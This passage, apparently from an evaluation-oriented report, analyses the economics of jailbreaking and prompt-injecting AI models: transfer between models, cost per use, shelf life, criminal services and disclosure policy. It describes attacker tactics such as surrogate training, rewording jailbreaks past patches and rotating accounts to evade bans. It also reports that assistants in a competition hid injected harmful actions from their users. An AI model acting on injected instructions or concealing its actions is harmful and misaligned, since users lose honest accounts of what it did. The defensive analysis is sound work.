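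If an attack never succeeds in this test, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.7%, by the rule of three. The jailbreak can also make a model more cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the requests when the researcher asked directly, but none with the jailbreak. Most of the 15 answers gave what the model described as public knowledge. Evaluators should also run the requests without the jailbreak, so they don't credit an attack with answers the model gives anyway.

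### Why attacks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether models that process text in similar ways share weaknesses. They sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and collected ten answers to each. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors in each model's representations, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. They also checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other.

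The prediction was never poor for very similar models, but it ranged from poor to good for dissimilar ones. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Because this is only a correlation, Angell and colleagues also made models more similar on purpose. In each pair, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, and added examples of the trained model's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in two others. Jailbreaks transferred better in all three pairs after the training.

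An attacker could use this to build a better practice target without sending any harmful requests to the protected model. At the 1.4 cents per exchange calculated earlier for Fable 5.2, 52,000 harmless exchanges would cost about $700, plus training costs. A count of harmful or flagged queries would not include this expense. However, Angell and colleagues tested the idea only on open models without separate filters.

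Ball and colleagues examined the models' internal activity to explain why some suffixes transfer better than others. This activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, and the average difference is known as the refusal direction. Suffixes transferred best if they pushed the activity strongly away from that direction. Attacks succeeded more easily on requests that produced less activity along it to begin with. Shifts in other directions mattered less, and their importance varied by model.

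*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained on the same data share jailbreaks, as these reasons suggest they might. The study used 150 models of one billion parameters. There were 25 sets of pretraining data, three separate pretraining runs on each set, and two separate runs of the same safety training on each pretrained model. The table shows how closely pairs of models matched in which of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts worked on them. A prompt counts as reliable if it works at least nine times in ten.

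| What the two models share | Correlation of success rates | Reliable prompts that stay reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing training data made little difference unless the models also came from the same training run. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. An evaluator who tests one model therefore can't assume that the most effective attack on it will also be the most effective on a retrained version.

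Attackers with a collection of attacks lose less than these figures suggest. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on a model trained on different data. The prompts worked about 92% as often on the second model. Chang and colleagues picked the prompts using half of the first model's answers and scored them on the other half, so luck did not skew the comparison. The models were small and had no filters, and the automatic judge missed many refusals. The results are still a good reason to expect the most reuse among products built on the same open base model, since those share a pretraining run.

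### What filters and patches do to reuse

In the competition, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks that covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the weakness lies in how models generally learn to follow instructions. If so, an attack found on one product could work on many others because companies use similar training methods, even when they share no data.

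Separate filters are the main reason to doubt that a jailbreak that works on one model will work on another. An attack on a filtered product has to get past both the model and filters that the developer trained independently. For example, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 blocked all 179 jailbreak requests with reasoning on, while the unfiltered Llama 4 Maverick answered nearly all of them. Angell and colleagues also recommend external filters, because training a surrogate to imitate the model does not reproduce them.

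Attackers can reuse a method against different companies' filters. AISI spent months developing a method that worked against both Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, although it had to run a separate search for each company's filters.

Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because developers patch the widely shared ones, so they adapted the underlying ideas and wrote new versions. DeepSeek V4-Pro is an exception. Its released weights will stay vulnerable because nobody can patch copies that people have already downloaded. For a closed product, an evaluator should report the success rates of both the exact text and the adapted idea, and how long the adaptation took. A low rate for exact copies may only show that the developer has blocked some well-known wording.

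### Adding the transfer rate to the cost per use

If an attack works on one model and has a transfer rate of t to each of n − 1 others, the attacker can expect it to work on

1 + t × (n − 1) models

Trying it on the other models also costs something. The earlier formula then becomes

cost per use = (finding cost + cost of checks) / (uses per model × expected number of models) + per-use cost

Suppose an attack costs $5,000 to find and $1 to use, and the attacker would use it 500 times on each model where it works. On one model, each use costs an average of $11, including the cost of finding the attack. The next table adds ten other models and assumes that checking the attack on each one costs $100. The rates of 2.5%, 16% and 45% come from the competition's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respectively.

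| Transfer rate | Expected number of models | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $13.00 |
| 2.5% | 1.25 | $10.60 |
| 16% | 2.6 | $5.62 |
| 45% | 5.5 | $3.18 |
| 80% | 9 | $2.33 |

At a transfer rate below 2%, the checks cost more than they save. At higher rates, they produce savings only if the attacker wants the extra answers. An attacker who needs only 500 answers can get them all from the first model and has no reason to try the others.

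For an attacker who wants one well-protected model and searches on an easier one, the calculation is different:

expected cost = (finding cost on the easier model + cost of a check) / transfer rate

If an attack costs $50 to find on the easier model and $10 to check on the protected one, a transfer rate of 2.5% gives an expected cost of $2,400 per successful attack. Searching directly on the protected model costs $5,000, so a transfer rate that looks negligible in a matrix can halve the cost of an attack. Searching on the easier model first is cheaper at any transfer rate above 1.2%.

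The same formula shows whether a public jailbreak is worth adapting. Suppose an exact copy is free to obtain, costs $10 to check, and works 2% of the time. The expected cost per success is $500. If 45 minutes of adaptation adds about $80 per attempt and raises the success rate to 30%, the expected cost falls to $300.

These calculations assume that each new attack has an independent chance of working. If the protected model's filter detects the idea all the attacks share, the hundredth will fail for the same reason as the first, and the attacker will have spent $6,000 finding and checking them.

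## Counting the people who reuse an attack before it is blocked

The transfer tests above measure how far one attacker can stretch an attack. Other people may have it too, and they can go on using it until the developer blocks it. A rough estimate of the total is

uses = people × uses per day × shelf life

where "uses per day" is the average for one person and the shelf life is in days. Suppose a jailbreak costs $5,000 to find and $1 to use, and everyone who has it uses it five times a day. The table compares one person who keeps it private with a group of 200 who share it.

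| People | Shelf life | Uses | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 days | 10 | $501 |
| 1 | 60 days | 300 | $17.67 |
| 200 | 2 days | 2,000 | $3.50 |
| 200 | 60 days | 60,000 | $1.08 |

If the developer blocks the shared jailbreak after two days instead of 60, the cost per use rises only from $1.08 to $3.50, but the group loses 58,000 uses. A claim that gives only the cost per use would leave out most of the benefit of a fast patch.

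The formula also assumes that the number of people stays the same. If ten more people learn of the jailbreak every day, they use it 150 times in two days and 91,500 times in 60 days, which is 610 times as many, rather than the 30 times given by the formula. A fast patch is then worth far more than the formula implies. But if a popular account posts the jailbreak and most readers try it the same day, a patch two days later comes too late to stop them.

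### Jailbreaks in online communities in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They came from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, and included 1,405 jailbreaks posted by 803 accounts. Of these accounts, 79% posted a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining their jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average.

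The researchers then sorted jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 groups. Most groups were small, and an average of two accounts shared each small group's jailbreaks over 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. These figures count only people who posted a version, so the number who copied one may be much higher. One Reddit forum dedicated to jailbreaks had about 13,500 members.

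One group of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, because people on Discord had asked others not to repost them where the developer might notice.

To find out how long the jailbreaks worked, Shen and colleagues tested 55 of them, five from each of the 11 largest groups, on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success with a jailbreak | Success without one |
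|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2023 | 68.5% | 41.0% |
| June 13, 2023 | 67.1% | 41.3% |
| November 6, 2023 | 10.3% | 41.6% |

A typical jailbreak already in circulation in March could therefore have worked for at least 104 days and perhaps as long as 250. By November, a question was much less likely to be answered with a jailbreak than without one. The rates without a jailbreak were high because many of the test questions asked for things like financial or health advice.

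### Criminal services and their income

People also sell this kind of access. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground markets and forums for terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings up to October 2023. After filtering these with GPT-4 and checking the results by hand, they had 25 listings for 14 services that offered help with malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Some services jailbroke a commercial model, and others ran a model without safeguards.

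Prices ranged from a one-time fee of $5 to $199 a month. Two services charged per message, one ten cents and the other less than two cents. These prices are closer to a per-use cost than to a finding cost, as one would expect if sellers spread the cost of the attack over many customers.

The best-known service, WormGPT, took payment in cryptocurrency, so anyone who knew its addresses could add up the payments. Lin and colleagues found 84 payments worth $28,325 between July 20 and September 12, 2023. If each payment was a separate purchase, WormGPT had at most 84 customers in those eight weeks. The payments don't show how much customers used the service, or even that it worked. The researchers paid for WormGPT and two other services but never received access to any of them.

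Free versions probably reached far more people. The study also found 198 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public platforms where users can build and share chatbots. Those on FlowGPT had been used about 10,600 times each on average, compared with about 3,800 times for a sample of popular harmless ones. Some of the uses of malicious chatbots may not have been harmful requests, but the average is close to the 10,000 uses in the earlier cost examples.

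### Forums and resold access in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence suggests that jailbreaks of mainstream chatbots now stop working much sooner. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied 97,895 cybercrime forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely. After late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually worked only "for a week or a few days". Many turned to open models, where jailbreaks keep working because the models don't change. However, users found these models slower and less useful. In an update covering the first half of 2026, jailbreaks of mainstream chatbots had become more elaborate.

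These are users' own reports, and people with a jailbreak that still works have a reason to keep quiet about it. The study also covers low-level crime forums rather than states or professional gangs. Even so, a few days is a better guess for how long a public jailbreak of a leading closed model lasts in 2026 than the months that Shen and colleagues' data suggest for 2023.

Most shared jailbreaks may not work by the time someone copies them. *PrompTrend* (2025) traced jailbreaks to the platform where they first appeared, which was Discord for 42.9% of them. Those from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from GitHub 1.3%. At Discord's rate, someone who tries jailbreaks at random needs an average of 36 attempts to succeed once, which costs about 50 cents at 1.4 cents per attempt. If the developer flags all 35 failures and each flag costs the attacker $1 in lost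 accounts, as in the earlier invented example, the total is about $35. Copying an attack therefore costs a little money, but others can avoid this expense if someone vouches for an attack that works.

People can also avoid jailbreaking by running uncensored models on their own computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three underground forums and found users sharing instructions for doing this as a free alternative to paid criminal services.

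Account rules limit reuse only if another account is hard to get. Hughes, Collier and Thomas describe a lively trade in chatbot accounts and ban-evasion services, along with many fake offers of access to Claude in 2026. Attackers can also buy stolen access. The security company Pillar Security set up decoy AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions on them in December 2025 and January 2026. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) links the attacks to a marketplace that sold unauthorized access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. At those discounts, a 1.4-cent attempt would cost between 0.6 and 0.8 cents, though the buyer may benefit more from not risking an account of their own.

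But buyers don't always get the model they pay for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. Of the 24 models they tested from three of these resellers, 11 failed an identity check. Some answers were less harmful than those from the official service, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness. An evaluator who tests a jailbreak through a reseller may therefore be measuring a different model from the one named in the claim.

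Forum and market data also miss attacks that people share in private. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. An organization like that needs to find or learn a technique only once and can then teach it to any number of people without posting it on a public forum.

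### Free publication as a subsidy

If a hobbyist pays to find a jailbreak and posts it for free, everyone else pays only the per-use cost, which is $1 in the $5,000 example. Someone who would spend at most $50 on an answer would never have searched for the jailbreak, but can now afford to use it. Publication makes misuse cheaper for people who were already willing to pay for an attack, and possible for many who were not. The claim that the jailbreak "costs $5,000 to find" is still true, but nobody else has to pay that amount while the jailbreak still works.

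Free jailbreaks also compete with paid ones. In a 2024 forum post quoted by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, people who said they had developed a well-known criminal chatbot admitted that anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak. The researchers suggest tracking what illegal image services charge to measure how well safeguards work, but free jailbreaks make those prices hard to interpret. A rising price could mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, but a low one may only mean that somebody is giving them away.

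The best-known publisher of free jailbreaks is a pseudonymous hobbyist called Pliny the Liberator. In August 2025, Pliny announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's new open-weight models and claimed it made them help with drugs, weapons and malware. OpenAI was offering $500,000 in a challenge to find and report new risks in the models, but Pliny posted the result publicly instead, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025).

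Pliny also claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic disputed this and said the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak. Readers either got a valuable attack for free or, if Anthropic was right, paid for failed attempts when they copied it and risked a ban. An evaluator should therefore try to reproduce a published jailbreak before setting its finding cost to zero.

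### One planted instruction and many assistants

A prompt injection can reach many people without anyone sharing it, because every AI assistant that reads the planted instruction gives the attack another chance to work. Each further use takes almost no extra effort or money from the attacker.

The table gives estimates of how many users the attack would affect if 1,000 assistants read a planted instruction every day. The estimates are based on success rates from the prompt-injection competition described earlier.

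| Success rate | Users affected per day | In 2 days | In 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (all attempts on Claude Opus 4.5) | 5 | 10 | 300 |
| 8.5% (all attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 85 | 170 | 5,100 |
| 50% (successful attacks on Opus 4.5, run again) | 500 | 1,000 | 30,000 |

The first two rates include attempts participants made while still looking for an attack that worked. An attacker would normally test instructions first and plant only one that had succeeded, so the last row is closer to the success rate such an attacker could get.

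Even so, it is an upper estimate. The participants could see the assistant's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the reruns repeated the same tasks. An attacker using a public web page would face assistants with different tasks and tools. Still, the best attacks adapted well. Dziemian and colleagues identify five templates that worked across several models and at least three tasks each with only small changes. One person supplied all the successful versions of each of the first four templates, and nine people supplied those of the fifth. In an earlier competition, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyzes, most attacks also fitted one task and one model, but a significant minority worked on others with minimal changes.

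A planted instruction lasts longer if its victims don't notice it. In most of the competition's tasks, an attack succeeded only if the assistant performed the harmful action and also didn't mention it in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 hid the action in only about 24% of the cases where it performed it, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it performed the action in about 2% of attempts. A claim about how often an assistant does something harmful should use the 2% figure, but the 0.5% figure is more relevant to how long an attack remains usable, because a user who sees what happened can report it, and the owner of the page can then delete the instruction even if the developer never changes the model.

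### How patches end reuse

A patch can block the wording of an attack or the idea behind it. OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 seems to have blocked mainly the wording. It refused even simple arithmetic questions when they came with a known jailbreak, which suggested to Shen and colleagues that OpenAI had added a safeguard to recognize the jailbreaks themselves.

Automatic rewording undid part of this protection, raising the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. For the most effective jailbreak, the rate rose from 48% to as much as 86%. Exceeding the original rate took fewer than ten rewordings on average. The patch also failed to block some less popular jailbreaks. Three of the 129 that the researchers tested from smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time.

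The $5,000 jailbreak shows how much this matters. Suppose the developer blocks every version after two days, and the group of 200 people wants to continue for 60 days. They need 30 versions in all. If each new version takes 45 minutes of rewording, or about $80 at the earlier hourly rate, the cost is

$5,000 + 29 × $80 = $7,320

That is 12 cents per use over 60,000 uses, so the average cost, including the $1, rises only from $1.08 to $1.12. If each patch blocks the idea and the group has to find a new $5,000 attack every time, the 30 attacks cost $150,000 and the average is $3.50. In the first case, the developer's 29 patches barely raise the attackers' average cost, although each patch would have looked successful in a test of the exact wording it blocked.

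Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the filter it trained during the Fable 5 suspension would be easier to interpret if it came with a rate for reworded versions of the attack.

Retiring a model can also end an attack. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the criminal services that Lin and colleagues had studied stopped working. By March, only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained were still available. The researchers also reported malicious chatbots to the platforms that hosted them, but this had less effect. Several months later, 87 of 125 were still available on Poe and 63 of 73 on FlowGPT.

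### Account bans and monitoring across conversations

A ban stops one account from using an attack but leaves the attack working for everyone else. Its effect on the banned person depends on how quickly they can switch to another account, and software can automate the switch. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects, 93% of them created in 2026, that let other programs use the free versions of AI products without permission. The projects contained 1,588 routes to an AI service, and on 304 of them (19%) the software could choose or rotate between several accounts.

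The projects provide free computing rather than harmful help, but someone could use the same software to continue an attack after a ban. If one of ten accounts is banned, the software can keep using the other nine. Developers can also block devices or internet addresses, and forum users have responded by using banks of mobile phones and connections routed through private homes. All of this costs money, so bans still deter people with only one account and little patience.

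Copies of a jailbreak resemble one another, so monitoring across many conversations can find the attack even if each copy comes from a different account. Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreaks by their wording, and Dziemian and colleagues grouped prompt injections by their meaning. A developer could apply either method to stored conversations.

Widespread use can therefore shorten the time before an attack is blocked. Suppose the developer has a one-in-1,000 chance of recognizing the attack each time someone uses it, and then needs two days to build a patch.

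| People | Uses per day | Average time to detection | Uses before detection | Uses while the developer builds the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 200 days | 1,000 | 10 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1 day | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The attack gets about 1,000 uses before detection in both cases, but the group reaches that number in a day, while the single user takes more than six months. Attackers therefore have a good reason to keep a jailbreak private, as the Discord users tried to do. For the same reason, an evaluator shouldn't combine the largest plausible number of people with the longest plausible shelf life. The calculation fails if the monitoring can't recognize the technique, because the next thousand uses would also go unnoticed.

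In this example, most uses of a popular attack come after detection. Cutting the time to build a patch from two days to one would prevent 1,000 uses, whereas doubling the chance of detection would prevent only about 500.

### Whether to publish a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it privately or publish it. Publishing it lets more people use it, but may also force the developer to fix it sooner. Suppose a developer fixes published jailbreaks in two days and privately reported ones in 60. If publication gives the jailbreak to 200 people who each use it five times a day, they use it 2,000 times before the fix. After a private report, only people who already had the jailbreak or find it on their own use it. At the same rate, each of them uses it 300 times in 60 days.

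2,000 / 300 ≈ 6.7

So if seven or more such people have the jailbreak, publication leads to fewer harmful uses than a private report, and if six or fewer have it, publication leads to more. If the developer also fixes privately reported jailbreaks in two days, publication only adds to the harm. A researcher usually can't know how many others have the attack, but can learn from experience how quickly a developer responds.

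Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that private reporting often gets no response. By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok) exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both authors look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better reporting channels, but the case shows how a private report can fail to shorten the time an attack keeps working.

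They also criticize the terms of the existing programs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons require a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Some testers say they stay away because of these agreements, which makes an unclaimed bounty weaker evidence that a model is hard to break. Anthropic's newer program for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but has no such agreement. Participants may tell other affected developers and may publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic.

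The proposal would extend similar terms to other kinds of harm. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Developers would accept reports all year, publish the criteria they use to grade them, and share data about jailbreaks with one another. Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over handling the reports and notify every affected developer at the same time. It would also publish how long each model's developer takes to fix a jailbreak. Calculations like those above would then use these times instead of guesses about how long a jailbreak keeps working.

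This is modeled on CERT/CC, a US center that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. AISI explored a similar approach with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in September 2025. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

Google rejects the comparison with software flaws, saying that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that reporting them within its products is better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting forms and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a technique. The evidence on fixes is mixed. Simple rewording got around the 2023 patch to GPT-3.5, while Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 stops nearly every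 use of the reported technique. If a fix takes many months, publishing at a set deadline would reveal details of an attack that still works. For a model with open weights, publication can't force a fix, so it mostly spreads the attack.

Another objection is that publishing a new, complex attack could give ordinary users something they would not have invented. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) argues this because it found that jailbreak attempts in real conversations were no more complex than ordinary chats, even in communities dedicated to jailbreaking. It concludes that academic research may be the only source of truly new and complex attacks. The more elaborate jailbreaks on crime forums in 2026 suggest that academics are no longer the only source, if they ever were. But the argument still supports withholding the working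 details of a new attack, especially if using it takes much less skill than finding it.

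## Comparing the attack's cost with what the attacker gains

The 200 people who shared a $5,000 jailbreak in the earlier example paid between $1.08 and $3.50 per use. Whether that is cheap depends on what they gain from each answer. An attacker who wants to come out ahead will attack if

value × chance of success > cost per use

The value is the money the attacker gains if the plan works, or the amount the attacker would pay for that result. The chance of success is the chance that the model's answer leads to that result. It differs from the attack success rate because the cost per use already includes failed attempts to get an answer.

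*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, applies the same rule to internet crime. The average gain has to include failed attacks, and the cost has to include finding victims and turning access into money. A jailbreak may be a small part of that cost. For example, a thief with a stolen bank password usually needs a "money mule", who accepts a transfer and sends the money on in a form the bank can't reverse. A mule can do this only once or twice before the bank reverses the transfers. If mules are scarce, a cheaper way to write phishing emails produces more stolen passwords but little extra money.

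### A fraudster and a group with a single aim

Suppose again that a jailbreak costs $5,000 to find and $1 to use. A fraudster uses it to write messages to possible victims, and each message has a 2% chance of bringing in $100. The average gain is $2 per message, so the fraudster makes a profit if

$5,000 / number of messages + $1 < $2

which requires more than 5,000 messages. With 1,000 messages the fraudster loses $4,000, and with 10,000 the profit is $5,000.

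Now take a group that wants one catastrophic result and would pay $10 million for it. Getting the 200 answers it needs would raise its chance of success from zero to 1%, so the expected gain from one attempt is $100,000.

| | Fraudster, per message | Group, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $2 | $100,000 |
| Cost without any other uses | $5,001 | $5,200 |
| Cost if 10,000 answers share the finding cost | $1.50 | $300 |

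The fraudster attacks only if the cost of finding the jailbreak is spread over many messages, but the group attacks either way. To deter the group, the developer would have to raise the finding cost to almost $100,000 or the per-use cost to about $475. Raising the per-use cost to $2 would stop the fraudster, however many messages the fraudster sends. Blocking the jailbreak before the 5,000th message would also stop the fraudster, but the group needs it to work only 200 times.

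The rule assumes the attacker can afford the attack. A group with $3,000 can't pay for a $5,000 search for a jailbreak, even if it expects to gain $100,000. If someone else publishes the jailbreak, the group needs only $200, so reuse can matter for a catastrophic attack too.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most internet users neglect basic precautions and still escape harm in a given year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains this economically. The cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, barely rises with the number of targets, while a targeted attack takes effort for each one. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they must gain much more from each.

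The paper's figures come from other researchers' measurements. In one campaign, spammers sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800, or less than a thousandth of a cent per email. The same $2,800 would pay for only 386 targets if each took an hour of work at the minimum wage. In a separate phishing experiment, generic emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalized ones fooled 72%. If personalizing the spam had also multiplied its income by 4.5, each email would have earned about 0.003 cents more. Having Fable 5.2 write each email would cost about 500 times that, at the 1.4 cents per exchange calculated earlier. An AI model can automate personalization, but to profit from it the fraudster still needs a much cheaper model or richer victims.

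*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* by Florêncio and Herley (2011) extends the argument to attacks that need no effort per target. It supports its mathematical model with published surveys rather than new measurements. In one survey, 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet estimates put the share of users who have an account hijacked each year below 5%.

Florêncio and Herley illustrate the reason with invented figures. Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and software can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these three chances are independent, the attack opens one account in a million. If that account holds $100, the average gain is a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. If 100 attackers try the same attack, they share the $100. Some people remain easy victims, but the attacker can't tell who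 they are without paying to attack everyone.

A published jailbreak could have a similar effect on fraud. It lowers each fraudster's costs but brings in competitors who pursue the same victims, so the gain per message probably falls. A group that wants to cause a catastrophe doesn't face this competition. Both papers are about attackers who want money, so they are poor evidence that ideological attackers won't attack.

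### Attackers who keep using what works

In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2021), Allodi, Massacci and Williams tested a related idea on records of real attacks. Their model assumes that an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, is expensive to build but costs almost nothing to keep using. Attackers who target many computers therefore keep using an old exploit until enough owners have patched their machines to make a new exploit worth its cost.

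Allodi and colleagues studied records from Symantec's security software on more than a million computers, covering up to three years for each. They paired successive attacks and measured the time between them. When two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. Attackers also rarely exploited a second flaw in the same version of a program. The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The published code for one exploit was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second exploit took very little work to build.

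These patterns fit the model but don't prove it. The researchers couldn't see who launched the attacks or how much they earned, and their full regression explained only about 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. They acknowledge that a shortage of people who can build exploits might produce the same pattern.

Jailbreaks of closed models probably won't last as long as these exploits, because an AI developer can block a jailbreak for every customer at once. Computer owners install patches at different times, so an old exploit keeps working on some machines. Once a jailbreak is blocked, an attacker who wants to avoid work would reword it if that is enough, or switch to a model that nobody patches. Rewording it would be much like rearranging the Internet Explorer code, as someone did.

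The attacker in the model also delays because new exploits are expensive to build. If that cost fell to zero, the attacker would have no reason to wait. AISI's software finds a universal jailbreak for about $330 in queries. Someone who already has software like this has much less reason to keep using an old attack than the exploit writers in Symantec's data, which ends in 2013.

### How a safety case turns hours into risk

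The decision rule predicts whether one attacker will act, but a developer needs to know the total risk from all potential attackers. Some developers plan to address this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that safeguards keep attackers from using that ability.

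Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second form for a hypothetical developer. They consider novices who work alone, have less than $30,000, and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer estimates the risk in five steps:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Paid testers try to get the requests answered. Evaluators score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards) and plot each tester's progress against the time spent.
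3. The developer adds time for account bans. Testers keep their accounts, but whenever they would have lost one, the developer adds the time a separate team needed to get around the identity checks.
4. The developer combines the testers' curves and extends them, to estimate how long an attacker would take to get any number of requests answered.
5. An "uplift model" converts this time into expected harm.

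For the last step, experts estimate how many people make an attempt each year, how long they are willing to spend, and how much damage a success would cause. They also estimate how the chance of success grows with time, both without the AI model and with an unprotected version of it. Safeguards delay the attacker's progress, so

chance after work time + evasion time, with safeguards = chance after work time alone, without safeguards

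The annual risk is the number of attempts times the average chance of success times the damage per success. Subtracting the risk without the AI model gives the uplift, the risk that the deployed model adds. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without the model uses the success curve of the unprotected model, which must be a misprint.)

The next table uses invented figures. It assumes that ten people make an attempt each year and that each spends two months evading the safeguards for every month of useful work. They therefore need three months with the protected model to do what would take one month with the unprotected model.

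| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts per year | Chance without the model | Chance with the unprotected model | Chance with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 1 | 1% | 6% | 2.5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.016 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The protected model adds 0.024 expected successes per year, compared with 0.134 for the unprotected model. If a success causes $1 billion in damage, the safeguards reduce the added risk from $134 million a year to $24 million. If someone then publishes a universal jailbreak that takes no time to use, the added risk returns to $134 million a year until the developer blocks the jailbreak.

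It also matters whether attackers lose time once or with every request. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes two months, and using it takes no extra time. After three months, an attacker has done one month of useful work, as in the table. After 12 months, the attacker has done ten months instead of four. If ten months with the unprotected model give a 5.5% chance of success, the protected model adds 0.054 expected successes per year, more than twice as many as before. A developer who knew only how much testers had achieved after three months couldn't tell the two cases apart, but the shape of each tester's curve would show the difference.

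### Where the safety case is weakest

The developer in the example releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. Testing continues after release, and testers may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets. If the risk is about to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked this deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak that appears suddenly. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, because novices needed time to use the model's help.

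That delay wouldn't protect against an attacker who needs only a few answers and a few days to do serious damage. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem, so their example fits a slow weapons project better than a quick cyberattack.

The uplift model rests on six simplifying assumptions:

- Only attempts of at least two weeks can succeed.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
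- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The AI model affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- They want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Reuse makes that difficult for the second and third. A free jailbreak makes otherwise independent attempts dependent on each other, and it may attract people who would never have tried. If it doubled the number of attempts in the example to 20, the added risk would be 0.284 expected successes per year instead of 0.134. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak does not change the number of attempts.

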